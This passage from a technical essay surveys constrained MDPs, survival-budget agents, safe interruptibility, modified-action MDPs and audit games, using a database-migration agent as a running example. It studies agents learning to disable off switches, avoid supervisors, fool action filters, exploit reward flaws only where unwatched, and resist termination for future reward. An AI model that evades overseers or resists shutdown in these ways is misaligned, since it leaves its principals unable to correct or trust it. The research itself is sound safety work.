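Limits on averages can break the principle. Suppose that a coin flip sends the agent to one of two databases, where it will carry out many migrations. At database A the shortcut gains 3 over the careful route, as before, and at database B it gains 6. The agent may take an average of 0.2 shortcuts per migration, calculated before the coin flip. Its best policy is to use the whole allowance where the gain is larger:

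- At database A, it never takes the shortcut and earns 7 per migration.
- At database B, it takes the shortcut 40% of the time and earns 7 + 0.4 × 6 = 9.4.

This policy has an average payoff of 8.2, higher than any other policy's. But it is not optimal from either of the states it leads to if we apply the limit afresh there. At database B the agent takes twice as many shortcuts as the limit allows, and at database A it leaves unused an allowance worth 0.6 per migration. An inspector who saw only database B would wrongly conclude that the agent was breaking the rule.

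*On constrained Markov decision processes* (Haviv, 1996) showed that this can happen in multichain problems, where the agent can end up in separate sets of states that it never leaves, like the two databases. It also showed that sample-path limits, which apply to each run rather than to the average over all possible runs, avoid the difficulty. In the example, the agent would then take the shortcut 20% of the time at either database, for an average of 7.9. The company would give up 0.3 per migration to have a rule that an inspector could check at one database.

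Another way to restore the principle, used in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2012), is to keep the limit and give each later state its own constraint. In this example, the allowances are 0 at database A and 0.4 at database B. The policy is optimal from both states under these allowances, but someone now has to keep track of them.

### Is every goal a reward?

These results bear on the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's proposal that whatever we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. Szepesvári concludes that constrained MDPs really do differ from ordinary ones, and that the hypothesis is limiting for anyone whose problem includes constraints on values.

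In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel and colleagues (2021) prove a related result for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current step. Using three definitions of a task, they show that some tasks in some environments have no Markov reward that expresses them. For example, no reward in a one-step problem can make the 20/80 mixture the only optimal policy, because any reward that makes the mixture optimal also makes both pure policies optimal. They also give efficient algorithms that decide whether a task has a Markov reward and construct one if it does.

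*Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Bowling, Martin and colleagues, aims to identify exactly what conditions goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold. It shows that constrained MDPs can violate two of these conditions, independence and continuity, which are also among the standard axioms of expected utility. Both conditions fail in the migration example if we rank every policy that keeps to the limit above every policy that breaks it.

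Independence requires that if one policy is better than another, it stays better when we mix both with a third in the same proportions. Always migrating carefully is better than always taking the shortcut, which breaks the limit. If we mix each with careful migration, giving careful migration a weight of 80%, the first mixture is still careful migration, worth 7. The second takes the shortcut 20% of the time, keeps to the limit and is worth 7.6, so it is better than the first, which violates independence.

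Continuity requires that if a policy ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good. Careful migration is worse than the 20/80 policy but better than always taking the shortcut. Adding even a tiny chance of always taking the shortcut to the 20/80 policy breaks the limit, so every mixture of the two is worse than careful migration, which violates continuity.

One reply is that a limit on averages isn't a rational goal, and under Bowling and colleagues' definition it may not be. This reply seems to save the hypothesis by narrowing it, since people do set limits on average error rates and delays. But an agent can have an ordinary reward as its goal while the limit comes from outside. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), for example, represents the agent's mission with a reward and the norm with a separate logical constraint.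 In that case, the results count more against the idea that a designer can always build a limit into the reward than against the idea that reward describes what the agent wants.

### Limits that end the run

Some limits end the agent's run when it reaches them. Termination works like a penalty equal to the value of everything the agent would have done afterwards. Suppose each shortcut carries a 10% chance that the company ends the run, and the agent keeps what it has earned so far. If the rest of the run is worth $W$, the shortcut is worth $10 + 0.9W$ and the careful route $7 + W$, so the agent migrates carefully when $W$ is at least 30. Given ten migrations, it does the first six carefully and takes the shortcut in the last four, when the rest of the run is worth less than 30.

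Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study agents whose rewards also determine how long they can continue. They build on the survival bandit, a model of repeated choice in which every reward or loss changes the agent's budget and the process stops when the budget reaches zero. The budget cannot become negative, so an agent with budget $b$ that receives a reward of $R$ counts it as $\max(-b, R)$. The value of an action $a$ with budget $b$ at time $t$ is

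$$q_t(b, a) = E[\max(-b, R)] + \sum_{b' > 0} P(b' \mid b, a)\, v_{t+1}(b')$$

where $b'$ is the next budget and $v_{t+1}(b')$ is the value of continuing with it. The first term encourages risk, because losses larger than the budget cost the agent no more than the budget. The second encourages caution, because an agent that runs out of budget gets no future rewards. Nothing else in the model makes the agent like or dislike risk.

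In the paper's main example, an AI assistant can ask the user for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extremely detailed one. The reward represents the user's satisfaction, and the user leaves if the running total falls to zero. The last two columns of this table apply to an assistant with a budget of 10. For simplicity, the final column assumes that continuing is worth 200 whenever the budget is positive.

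| Action | Possible rewards | Mean reward | Value in the last round | Value if continuing is worth 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 | 201 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 | 188 |
| Extreme answer | 95% chance of 10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 | 199 |

In the last round, the assistant gives the extreme answer because the limit reduces the possible loss from 100 to 10. When many rounds remain, it asks for more detail instead of taking either bet, although both bets have a higher mean. Without a limit, it would give the moderate answer, so the limit can make the same agent take more risk or less.

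Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results. With a large enough budget, the agent picks the action with the highest mean reward. With a small budget and little time left, it picks the action with the best upside and ignores how bad the losses could be. Their condition for caution applies when one action always has the best chance of surviving the next step. The agent takes that action at low budgets if

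$$\beta \geq \frac{\varepsilon + \overline{v} - \underline{v}}{\overline{v}}$$

where $\beta$ is its smallest advantage in survival probability, $\varepsilon$ is the most that another action can gain over it in immediate reward, and $\overline{v}$ and $\underline{v}$ are the highest and lowest values of continuing. They expect the right-hand side to shrink as the horizon grows, because the value of continuing grows with the time left while the difference between a good and a bad budget may not. Over a long enough horizon, a small advantage in survival would then decide the choice.

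### When the agent does not bear the full loss

An agent's principal, the person or company it works for, may bear losses that the agent does not. In the last round of the assistant example, the extreme answer is worth 9 to the assistant but 4.5 to a principal who bears the whole loss of 100. That principal would prefer the moderate answer, which is worth 7.

Increasing the penalty for the worst outcome doesn't help if it already exceeds what the agent can lose. If the loss rises from 100 to 1,000, the assistant with a budget of 10 still counts it as 10. Similarly, if the migration agent can lose at most 5, a fine of 12 has the same effect as a fine of 5, so the detection probability needed to deter the shortcut rises from 0.25 to 0.6. If it can lose at most 2, no detection probability is high enough, because the agent gains 3 from the shortcut.

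Jarne Ornia and colleagues recommend rewarding a safe alternative instead. They prove that a principal who can change only the rewards for outcomes can rule out a bad outcome if some action shares no possible outcomes with the action that risks it. Asking for detail is such an action here, and in the last round a bonus of more than 8 for its neutral outcome would make the assistant choose it. Their further claim that, if asking were not available, it would be impossible to guarantee that the worst outcome never occurs at low budgets seems too strong. With one round left and a budget of 10, a bonus of 25 for a dissatisfied user makes the moderate answer worth 9.5, against 9 for the extreme one. This incentive works in the model, though a principal would have good reasons not to reward an assistant for dissatisfying people.

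An agent's choices can also differ from what its principal would want because the principal cares about a longer period than the agent plans for. An agent that plans only a few steps ahead gives too little weight to what it would lose by being stopped, so it takes risks that the principal would avoid. Making the agent plan further ahead can correct this. The planning period must be extended more when the safer action improves the agent's chance of survival only slightly.

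An agent can also have reason to gamble near the end when its losses are not capped. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studies an agent that bears its losses in full and falls into a permanent catastrophe if its position reaches zero. In one case, it can gain 1 for certain or take a bet with a 65% chance of gaining 24 and a 35% chance of losing 30. The bet gains 5.1 on average, but the agent refuses it in the 30 positions nearest the catastrophe, because a single loss could be catastrophic. In another case, both actions lose on average. The safe one loses 16, and the bet has a 40% chance of gaining 30 and a 60% chance of losing 50, for a mean of −18. The agent takes the bet in the 16 positions nearest the catastrophe. Playing safe would still lead to ruin, but winning the bet would delay it, and future losses count for less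 than present ones. Chen found gambling nearest the catastrophe in all 69 declining environments tested.

Many AI agents have budgets that can only decline, such as a fixed number of tool calls or tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). What happens when they run out therefore matters a lot. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) describes a search method that tracks both budgets. If the tool calls run out or the tokens run low before the search has produced an answer, the program stops exploring and makes the agent answer from the most promising unfinished path. The agent therefore loses less from being cut off than it would if the run ended without an answer.

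A budget can also make a penalty less effective. Suppose the migration agent has enough tokens for the shortcut but not for the careful route. Attempting the careful route would leave the records half copied, for a payoff of −5, so the agent's best alternative to the shortcut is now to ask a human, worth 6. To deter the shortcut, a fine of 12 now needs a detection probability of at least 1/3, up from 0.25.

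### Evidence from language models

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested language models on a small gambling game. A player starts with $1 and in each round chooses between a silver coin that always pays $1 and a golden coin that is equally likely to win or lose $10. The game stops if the player runs out of money. The golden coin pays $0 on average, but if debts don't count, it is the better first choice in a three-round game, with an expected final wealth of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for choosing silver first. In a ten-round game, silver is the better first choice.

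Three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI o3) and two models without extended reasoning (GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash) all chose silver in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the reasoning models chose gold when the prompt let them think as long as they needed and silver when it told them to answer quickly. The other two models chose silver.

This fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, and the researchers did not intend it as a statistical test. The prompt did not make clear whether a losing player would owe the rest of the $10. Both models without extended reasoning treated a loss as leaving them at −$9, so they may have been answering a different question rather than reasoning badly. In the ten-round game, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose silver, as the theory predicts, but did not follow the theory's reasoning. It valued the golden coin at 0 in the last round,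 which ignores the capped loss that had favoured gold in the shorter game.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports that the risk of dying changed how well simulated agents followed an instruction to fetch treasure, and interprets this as a survival instinct. The survival-bandit model offers a simpler explanation for some of this behaviour, since an agent that expects further reward from continuing has a reason to avoid being stopped, whatever else it wants. It does not explain why some language models' behaviour also changed with how the scenario was framed. Varying how much reward an agent can still get after surviving could distinguish the two explanations, because an agent that avoids termination only for later rewards should stop avoiding it when there are none left.

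## Supervisors that override the agent's action

A supervisor can let an agent choose an action and then make it take a different one. If the migration agent chooses the shortcut, the supervisor might stop the run. An agent that knows about the supervisor can treat this as another block. But many agents learn by trial and error, and the learning algorithm determines whether they take the supervisor into account. Some common algorithms produce agents that act as if nobody will override them, no matter how often the supervisor does so.

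### Safe interruptibility

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how people could interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. If we ignore the time it takes to go out, carrying in boxes earns only 0.5 on average. A robot that learns this will stay inside, although the designers wanted it to go out.

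Their solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than as an event in its environment. Let $\pi$ be the agent's own policy, $I(s)$ the chance that state $s$ calls for an interruption, $\pi^{INT}$ the policy that takes over, and $\theta$ a cap on how often this happens. The agent then takes action $a$ with probability

$$\theta I(s)\, \pi^{INT}(a \mid s) + (1 - \theta I(s))\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

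Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't prevent its policy $\pi$ from becoming optimal for a future without interruptions. The cap on the probability of interruption has to stay below 1 at first so that the agent can still try its other actions, but it can approach 1 as training continues.

The policy that earns the most reward under interruptions may not meet this definition. Suppose an agent in state 1 can earn 1 by moving to state 2, or 0.9 by staying. In state 2 it can earn another 1 by moving back, but an interruption there makes it take an action that earns 0. Each reward counts half as much as it would one step earlier. Without interruptions, moving back and forth is worth 2, while staying in state 1 is worth 1.8. If the agent is interrupted at least half the time in state 2, moving back and forth is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that maximises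 its actual reward stays in state 1 to avoid interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, is safely interruptible and that Sarsa, a close relative, is not. They also proved a weaker version for an idealised agent, which no computer could run, that learns to act optimally in any deterministic computable environment. They offer this agent as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent would have to resist being shut down.

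### The modified-action MDP

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this approach to a much wider range of overrides. Its modified-action MDP is an ordinary MDP with an added function, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, that gives the probability of executing action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent supplies policy $\pi$. In an ordinary MDP, this probability is $\pi(a \mid s)$. The virtual policy is the one the agent supplies, and the empirical policy is the one that results from $P_A$.

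If a supervisor allows only the actions in a set $A^C(s)$, for example, the function could be

$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s) / Z(s, \pi) & \text{if } a \in A^C(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $Z(s, \pi)$ is the total probability that the policy gives to allowed actions. Suppose the migration agent's policy is to take the shortcut with probability 0.5, migrate carefully with probability 0.3 and ask a human with probability 0.2. If the supervisor rules out only the shortcut, $Z$ is 0.5, so the agent ends up migrating carefully 60% of the time and asking 40% of the time. The formula doesn't work for an agent that always chooses the shortcut, because $Z$ is then 0, so a real supervisor also needs a default action.

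Although the shortcut never happens, this constraint works like a block rather than a restriction, because the agent can still supply any policy.

$P_A$ can also depend on what the policy would do in other states. A supervisor might run the policy in a simulation, or examine a neural network's activations, before allowing it to act. The same model covers changes to the action that are not intended as supervision, such as when a worn-out motor sometimes makes the wrong movement.

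### What different algorithms learn

Suppose the migration agent first chooses where to work. At the main terminal, a supervisor replaces 90% of shortcuts with stopping, which is worth 0. A backup terminal has no supervisor, but moving there lowers the agent's payoff by 4.

| Plan | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Main terminal, shortcut | 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 |
| Main terminal, careful migration | 7 |
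| Backup terminal, shortcut | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| Backup terminal, careful migration | 7 − 4 = 3 |

The simplest objective is reward maximisation, the usual one for an MDP:

$$\max_\pi E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t \,\middle|\, \pi\right]$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Evolution strategies optimise this objective by trying many policies and favouring those with the highest total reward. These totals include the effects of every override, so the learned policy responds to the supervisor. In the example, the agent learns to migrate carefully at the main terminal, which gives a payoff of 7.

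Most other algorithms learn about individual actions. They keep an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of the total reward that follows from action $a$ in state $s$, and adjust it after every step:

$$Q(S_t, A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t, A_t) + \alpha\left[R_t + \gamma V_{next} - Q(S_t, A_t)\right]$$

$S_t$ is the state, $A_t$ is the action that was actually executed, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $V_{next}$ is an estimate of what the next state is worth. Langlois and Everitt compare three algorithms that differ in how they calculate $V_{next}$:

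| Algorithm | Objective | $V_{next}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Bellman optimality | The highest $Q$ of any action in the next state |
| Virtual Sarsa | Virtual policy value | The $Q$ of an action drawn from the agent's own policy |
| Empirical Sarsa | Empirical policy value | The $Q$ of the action executed next |

When the supervisor replaces a shortcut with stopping, all three algorithms update the estimate for stopping, not the estimate for the shortcut. The shortcut's estimate therefore depends only on the 10% of attempts that go through, and it settles at 10. At the main terminal, an agent trained with any of the three algorithms chooses the shortcut.

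The algorithms can still lead the agent to different terminals. Q-learning assigns the main terminal a value of 10, its highest estimate for any action there, so the agent goes to it, tries the shortcut and earns 1 on average. More training doesn't help, because the calculation doesn't include $P_A$. Virtual Sarsa's estimate also reaches 10, because the agent's own policy comes to choose the shortcut every time as exploration fades. Langlois and Everitt prove that the Bellman optimality and virtual policy value objectives both lead to a policy that would be optimal if there were no overrides.

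Empirical Sarsa assigns the main terminal a value of 1, because the next action executed there is usually stopping. The agent therefore moves to the backup terminal and takes the shortcut there, for a payoff of 6. It accounts for overrides of its later actions but not of the one it is choosing now, so it doesn't consider going to the main terminal and migrating carefully. As a result, it is too willing to avoid the supervisor, and would give up as much as 9 in payoff to move, while the reward maximiser would give up at most 3. The reward maximiser's figure is the true value of escaping the limit, and is similar to a shadow price, which measures the value of loosening a constraint.

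These results hold if the program keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, and every action is executed infinitely often in every state. A supervisor who stopped every shortcut would violate the last condition. The estimate for the shortcut would stay at its arbitrary initial value, and the agent's behaviour could depend on that value.

Empirical Sarsa's objective may also have no solution, meaning that no policy is best by its own estimates. In Langlois and Everitt's example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 can finish with a reward of 2, finish with −2, or earn 1 and choose again. If its policy is certain to choose again, the supervisor makes it finish with −2 instead. As long as the policy sometimes finishes with 2, choosing again is worth at least 2.8, so the agent should always choose again. But if it always does, choosing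 again is worth only 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, and the agent should finish with 2.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) had linked sensitivity to overrides with on-policy learning, in which an algorithm learns the value of the policy it is following. Q-learning is off-policy, since it can learn about the best policy while following another. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still ignores overrides, so the distinction between on-policy and off-policy learning doesn't determine which algorithms are sensitive to them. Virtual Sarsa modifies Sarsa in essentially the same way that Orseau and Armstrong had proposed for making Sarsa safely interruptible.

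### Two ways to avoid an override

An agent that responds to overrides can avoid them in two ways. It can steer towards states where overrides happen less often, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt say an algorithm that favours such policies has an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also shape its policy so that the supervisor doesn't intervene in the current state, for example by choosing permitted actions or by making its neural network look harmless to a supervisor who examines it. They say an algorithm that favours these policies has an adversarial policy incentive.

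"Adversarial" is a strong word for some of this behaviour. An agent that migrates carefully because the supervisor would stop the shortcut is responding to a policy incentive, probably as the supervisor wants. But the same incentive can lead an agent to fool the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce adversarial examples, inputs that defeated the filter on its actions.

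To find out which algorithms have which incentive, they use causal influence diagrams, graphs in which arrows lead from causes to effects and special nodes mark decisions and utilities. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define a response incentive in these diagrams. A variable has one if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that an outside change to the variable would change the decision in at least some circumstances. For a diagram with a single decision, the test has two steps:

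1. Remove the arrow into the decision from any observation that gives no information about the utilities the decision can affect, beyond what the decision itself and the other observations already give.
2. See whether a path of arrows still leads from the variable to the decision. A response incentive is possible only if one does.

Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe a man who decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and whether his newspaper has arrived. The newspaper's arrival gives no information about how green the grass will be, so they remove the arrow from the newspaper to his decision. The path from the weather through the forecast to the decision remains, so his decision may respond to the weather.

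In the diagram for a modified-action MDP, the variable is $P_A$ and the decision is the choice of policy. A response incentive requires two routes from $P_A$ to the same reward, one that passes through the policy and one that doesn't. The type of incentive depends on where the routes meet:

- If they meet before the route through the policy has reached a state, a policy incentive is possible. For example, the policy and $P_A$ together determine the current action.
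- If they meet at a state or later, a state incentive is possible. For example, the policy affects the next state, and $P_A$ affects what happens there.

Reward maximisation allows both incentives. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa allow neither, because their objectives match a diagram in which $P_A$ has no effect on the executed actions. Empirical Sarsa allows only the state incentive, because its objective includes the effect of $P_A$ on later actions but not on the current one.

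*Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) points out that the test can rule out an incentive but can't establish that one is present or measure its strength. The result can also depend on what we count as the agent. If we model a Q-learner as an agent that chooses actions to obtain reward, it may have an incentive to control the next state. That incentive disappears if we model only the part that picks the action with the highest estimate, although the program is the same.

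The claim that Q-learning ignores overrides follows from the update rule, so it doesn't depend on this choice. But the claim covers only overrides. A Q-learner still learns to reach states that lead to more reward for other reasons, and some of those may be states where nobody is watching.

### A supervisor that simulates the agent

Langlois and Everitt tested the theory on a task in which the supervisor judges the agent by simulating it. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it is sent to the other. It can then complete the task honestly, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort.

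| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

Whenever the agent is about to act in reality, the supervisor runs the agent's policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort.

Four algorithms were each trained 100 times, for 10 million steps per run, and each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its runs. The final column below follows from the rewards and the 10% chance of being sent to the other place.

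| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploit | Exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploit | Exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Complete | Exploit | 2.7 |

An honest agent that chose reality and always completed the task would receive an average reward of 1.8. The first three algorithms began by choosing reality and completing the task there, because of how the program broke ties, and then learned policies that received less reward. The evolution strategy needed far more training data, but it found the policy with the highest reward, which behaves well only where the supervisor looks. Langlois and Everitt compare this to a treacherous turn, in which an agent cooperates until it can safely stop.

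They suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. This is a good reason to use them in testing, when somebody can read the logs and fix the reward. It is a weaker reason once the agent is in use, because an agent that ignores overrides keeps trying the forbidden action and the supervisor has to catch it every time. In the migration example, the Q-learner takes the shortcut without being stopped in 10% of tasks, while the reward maximiser never takes it.

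### The off switch and the whisky

Two of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds, in which an agent moves around a small grid, show why ignoring overrides isn't always desirable. In both, the agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point for each step.

In the off-switch world, the way to the goal passes through a square where the agent has a 50% chance of being interrupted and held in place until the episode ends. It can prevent this by taking a longer path over a button that disables the interruption. The designers want it to leave the button alone. In the whisky world, a flask on the direct path gives a bonus of 5, but an agent that drinks it then acts at random 90% of the time and struggles to reach the goal. The designers want the agent to walk around the flask.

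Langlois and Everitt trained the same four algorithms on slightly modified versions of both worlds:

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No algorithm does what the designers want in both worlds, because the interruption and the drunkenness affect learning in the same way. Both replace the agent's chosen action with another. An algorithm that ignores such replacements leaves the switch alone, but it also values the drunk agent's position as if the agent could still walk straight to the goal. (An agent that accounts for the switch may have another reason to leave it alone if it is unsure of its own goal, but these agents had no such doubts.)

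A designer can sometimes get both results by choosing which action to record. If the program records the action the agent chose rather than the one executed, Q-learning takes the replacement into account as part of the environment. The designer could record the chosen action for the whisky and the executed action for the switch. In the migration example, recording the chosen action would lower the estimate for the shortcut at the main terminal from 10 to 1, so the Q-learner would migrate carefully. The method works only if the override depends on the policy's action in the current state and not, for example, on a simulation of what the policy would do elsewhere.

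Leike and colleagues had already encountered this in experiments with small neural networks. In the off-switch world, A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press the button, while Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, didn't. But Rainbow got this result only after they changed its code to learn from the forced action, up, rather than the action it had chosen, left. They also turned off a common enhancement that uses the actual rewards from several steps at a time. With the enhancement on and set to three steps, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky, so the enhancement makes the algorithm partly sensitive to overrides again.

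An agent that ignores overrides can still respond to a supervisor in other ways. In another of the gridworlds, a supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see whether it is there. If it is, the agent loses 30 points for taking a forbidden short path. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to take the short path only when the supervisor was absent. This supervisor changes the reward, which all of these algorithms learn from.

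### Larger models

The convergence proofs apply to programs that store a separate estimate for every combination of state and action, and the neural networks in these experiments had only two hidden layers of 100 units. Large language models are very different from both, and developers often fine-tune them with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible.

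Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, on a single choice among actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The override favoured actions that the policy made unlikely. The evolution strategy learned to give the best action a low probability and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE divided its choices about equally between the two best actions and earned −0.54, less than the algorithms that ignored the override. Langlois and Everitt left a full explanation of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

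*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) analyses how a policy gradient changes when another policy takes over completely in certain states. The steps that policy controls contribute nothing to the update, so the agent's own policy can remain unreliable in the states that trigger the most interventions. But the rewards that follow an intervention should still affect what the agent learns about earlier steps. If so, the agent can learn to avoid states where interventions reduce its reward without learning to act differently in them, much like Empirical Sarsa. A2C also uses policy gradients, and its use of the button fits this prediction.

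*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) provides more direct evidence that trained policies can avoid interventions in unwanted ways. It compares two algorithms, RLIF and RIFT, on a simulated landing task where the rule for intervening depends on vertical velocity. Both learned to avoid interventions, but RLIF did so by staying away from the ground, while RIFT learned to land. In another test, the policy should have stayed as it was before training, but ending episodes early was enough to make it avoid interventions, and its success rate collapsed. Even an algorithm that ignores overrides could learn from an early ending, because the ending is part of the environment rather than a replaced action.

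*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* (2025) applies the modified-action MDP to a language model that makes suggestions to a group working on a problem. The group may reinterpret a suggestion before acting on it, which corresponds to the override. The paper argues, with some experimental support, that a model trained to be optimal when its suggestions are not reinterpreted does worse when they are, so ignoring the modification is a weakness here, as in the whisky example.

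*The Oversight Game* (2025) fine-tunes a language model with 30.5 billion parameters to decide whether to act or ask, while a second policy, standing in for the human, decides whether to trust or oversee it. The tasks involve using tools, for example to give a guest access to a smart lock, and average two or three decision points each. The model is much larger than those in the gridworlds, but the experiment addresses a different question. Both policies learn from a shared reward, so the agent has a reason to cooperate with oversight instead of being unable to learn about it.

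None of these studies shows whether the gridworld results carry over to large models. A direct test would train the same large model with different update rules, override some of its actions, and check whether it learned to disable the override. Even if the results did carry over, a language model could read about its supervisor in a prompt or a file and plan around overrides that its training never taught it to avoid.

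*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, without the agent being able to tamper with their means of doing so. It advises developers to build overrides outside the agent's reasoning loop, with system-level privileges. This can remove the agent's option to disable the overrides, but an agent that responds to overrides would still have a reason to work where operators are less likely to use them.

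## Inspectors with incentives of their own

The supervisors in the gridworlds follow a fixed rule, even when an agent learns to evade it. Many auditors instead choose how often to inspect, and they tend to inspect less when there are fewer violations to find. A tougher penalty that deters violations can therefore also lower the chance of detection, which weakens the deterrent.

### A violation as a gamble

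Gary Becker set out his theory of crime in a 1968 essay. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974) assumes that people commit an offence if its expected utility exceeds the utility they could get by using their time and resources in other ways. Different benefits and costs are enough to explain why some people offend and others don't, so offenders need not have unusual motives.

But enforcement costs money. In Becker's simplest version, the cost rises with the number of convictions, which is the number of offences multiplied by the probability of conviction. The state should choose the probability and the punishment that minimise the total loss to society, including the harm from offences and the cost of enforcement. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, notes that this implies an optimal amount of crime, since preventing crime is costly.

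The shortcut gains the migration agent 3 more than the careful route, so a loss of 12 deters the agent if the detection probability is at least 25%, as we calculated earlier. This assumes that the company can set the probability and that it then stays fixed.

### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, argues that this assumption leads to wrong predictions. He compares two decisions: whether to go out without an umbrella when it may rain, and whether to speed when the police may be nearby. Both have two acts, two states of the world and four payoffs, but the weather does not depend on how many people go out, whereas the police have more reason to patrol when more people speed. Tsebelis uses the name "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a rational opponent as a fixed probability, after the castaway who behaves as if he were alone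 until he finds a footprint.

In his model, drivers prefer to speed if there are no police and to obey the limit if there are. The police prefer to enforce the limit if drivers speed and to save the effort if they don't. No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the police always patrol, drivers slow down, so the police stop patrolling. Drivers then speed again, so the police return.

The only equilibrium has both sides randomising. Drivers randomise only if the patrol rate makes speeding and obeying equally good for them. Similarly, the rate of speeding has to leave the police indifferent between patrolling and staying away. The equilibrium patrol rate therefore depends on the drivers' payoffs, and the rate of speeding depends on the payoffs of the police. If the fine goes up, drivers may slow down at first, but the police respond by patrolling less, and in the new equilibrium drivers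 speed as often as before. Tsebelis draws the same conclusion about rewards for obeying the law.

A legislator commits the fallacy by raising the fine and expecting the patrols to continue unchanged. It isn't a mistake for a driver to take the chance of meeting a patrol as given, because his speed today doesn't affect where the police already are.

### Solving the game

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to a pair of AI models. A solver produces an answer, and an auditor decides whether to check it. The paper assumes that the solver gains something by misbehaving, because ordinary training can reward a persuasive wrong answer. "Incentive" here means only that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely, so the model doesn't need to think about rewards.

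Suppose the migration agent is the solver. Its payoffs are measured relative to compliance. It gains 3 from a violation that goes uncaught and loses 12 from one that an audit catches. The auditor gains 5 for catching a violation, loses 1 for every audit, and loses another 3 if the audit finds nothing wrong. For now, audits are always accurate. The table gives the agent's payoff first and the auditor's second.

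| | Audit | No audit |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |
| Violate | −9, 4 | 3, 0 |

As in the speeding game, one side always wants to change its choice, so we look for probabilities that leave both sides indifferent.

1. If the auditor audits with probability $p$, a violation is worth $3(1-p) - 9p = 3 - 12p$ to the agent. Compliance is worth 0, so the agent is indifferent when $p = 3/12 = 25\%$.
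2. If the agent complies with probability $c$, an audit is worth $4(1-c) - 4c = 4 - 8c$ to the auditor. Not auditing is worth 0, so the auditor is indifferent when $c = 4/8 = 50\%$.

Agarwal and colleagues give the general formulas:

$$c^* = \frac{r_{catch} - r_{audit}}{r_{catch} + r_{fp}}, \qquad p^* = \frac{\Omega}{r_A - r_M}$$

Here $r_{catch}$ is the auditor's reward for a catch, $r_{audit}$ is its loss from each audit, and $r_{fp}$ is its loss from a false positive. $\Omega$ is the agent's gain from a violation, and $r_A - r_M$ is the reward gap.

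If the company doubles the gap to 24, the audit rate falls to 3/24, or 12.5%, and compliance stays at 50%, so the share of tasks with an undetected violation rises from 37.5% to 43.75%. The next table compares this with other changes to the original game.

| Change | Audit rate | Compliance | Tasks with an undetected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Reward gap rises from 12 to 24 | 12.5% | 50% | 43.75% |
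| Gain from violating falls from 3 to 1.5 | 12.5% | 50% | 43.75% |
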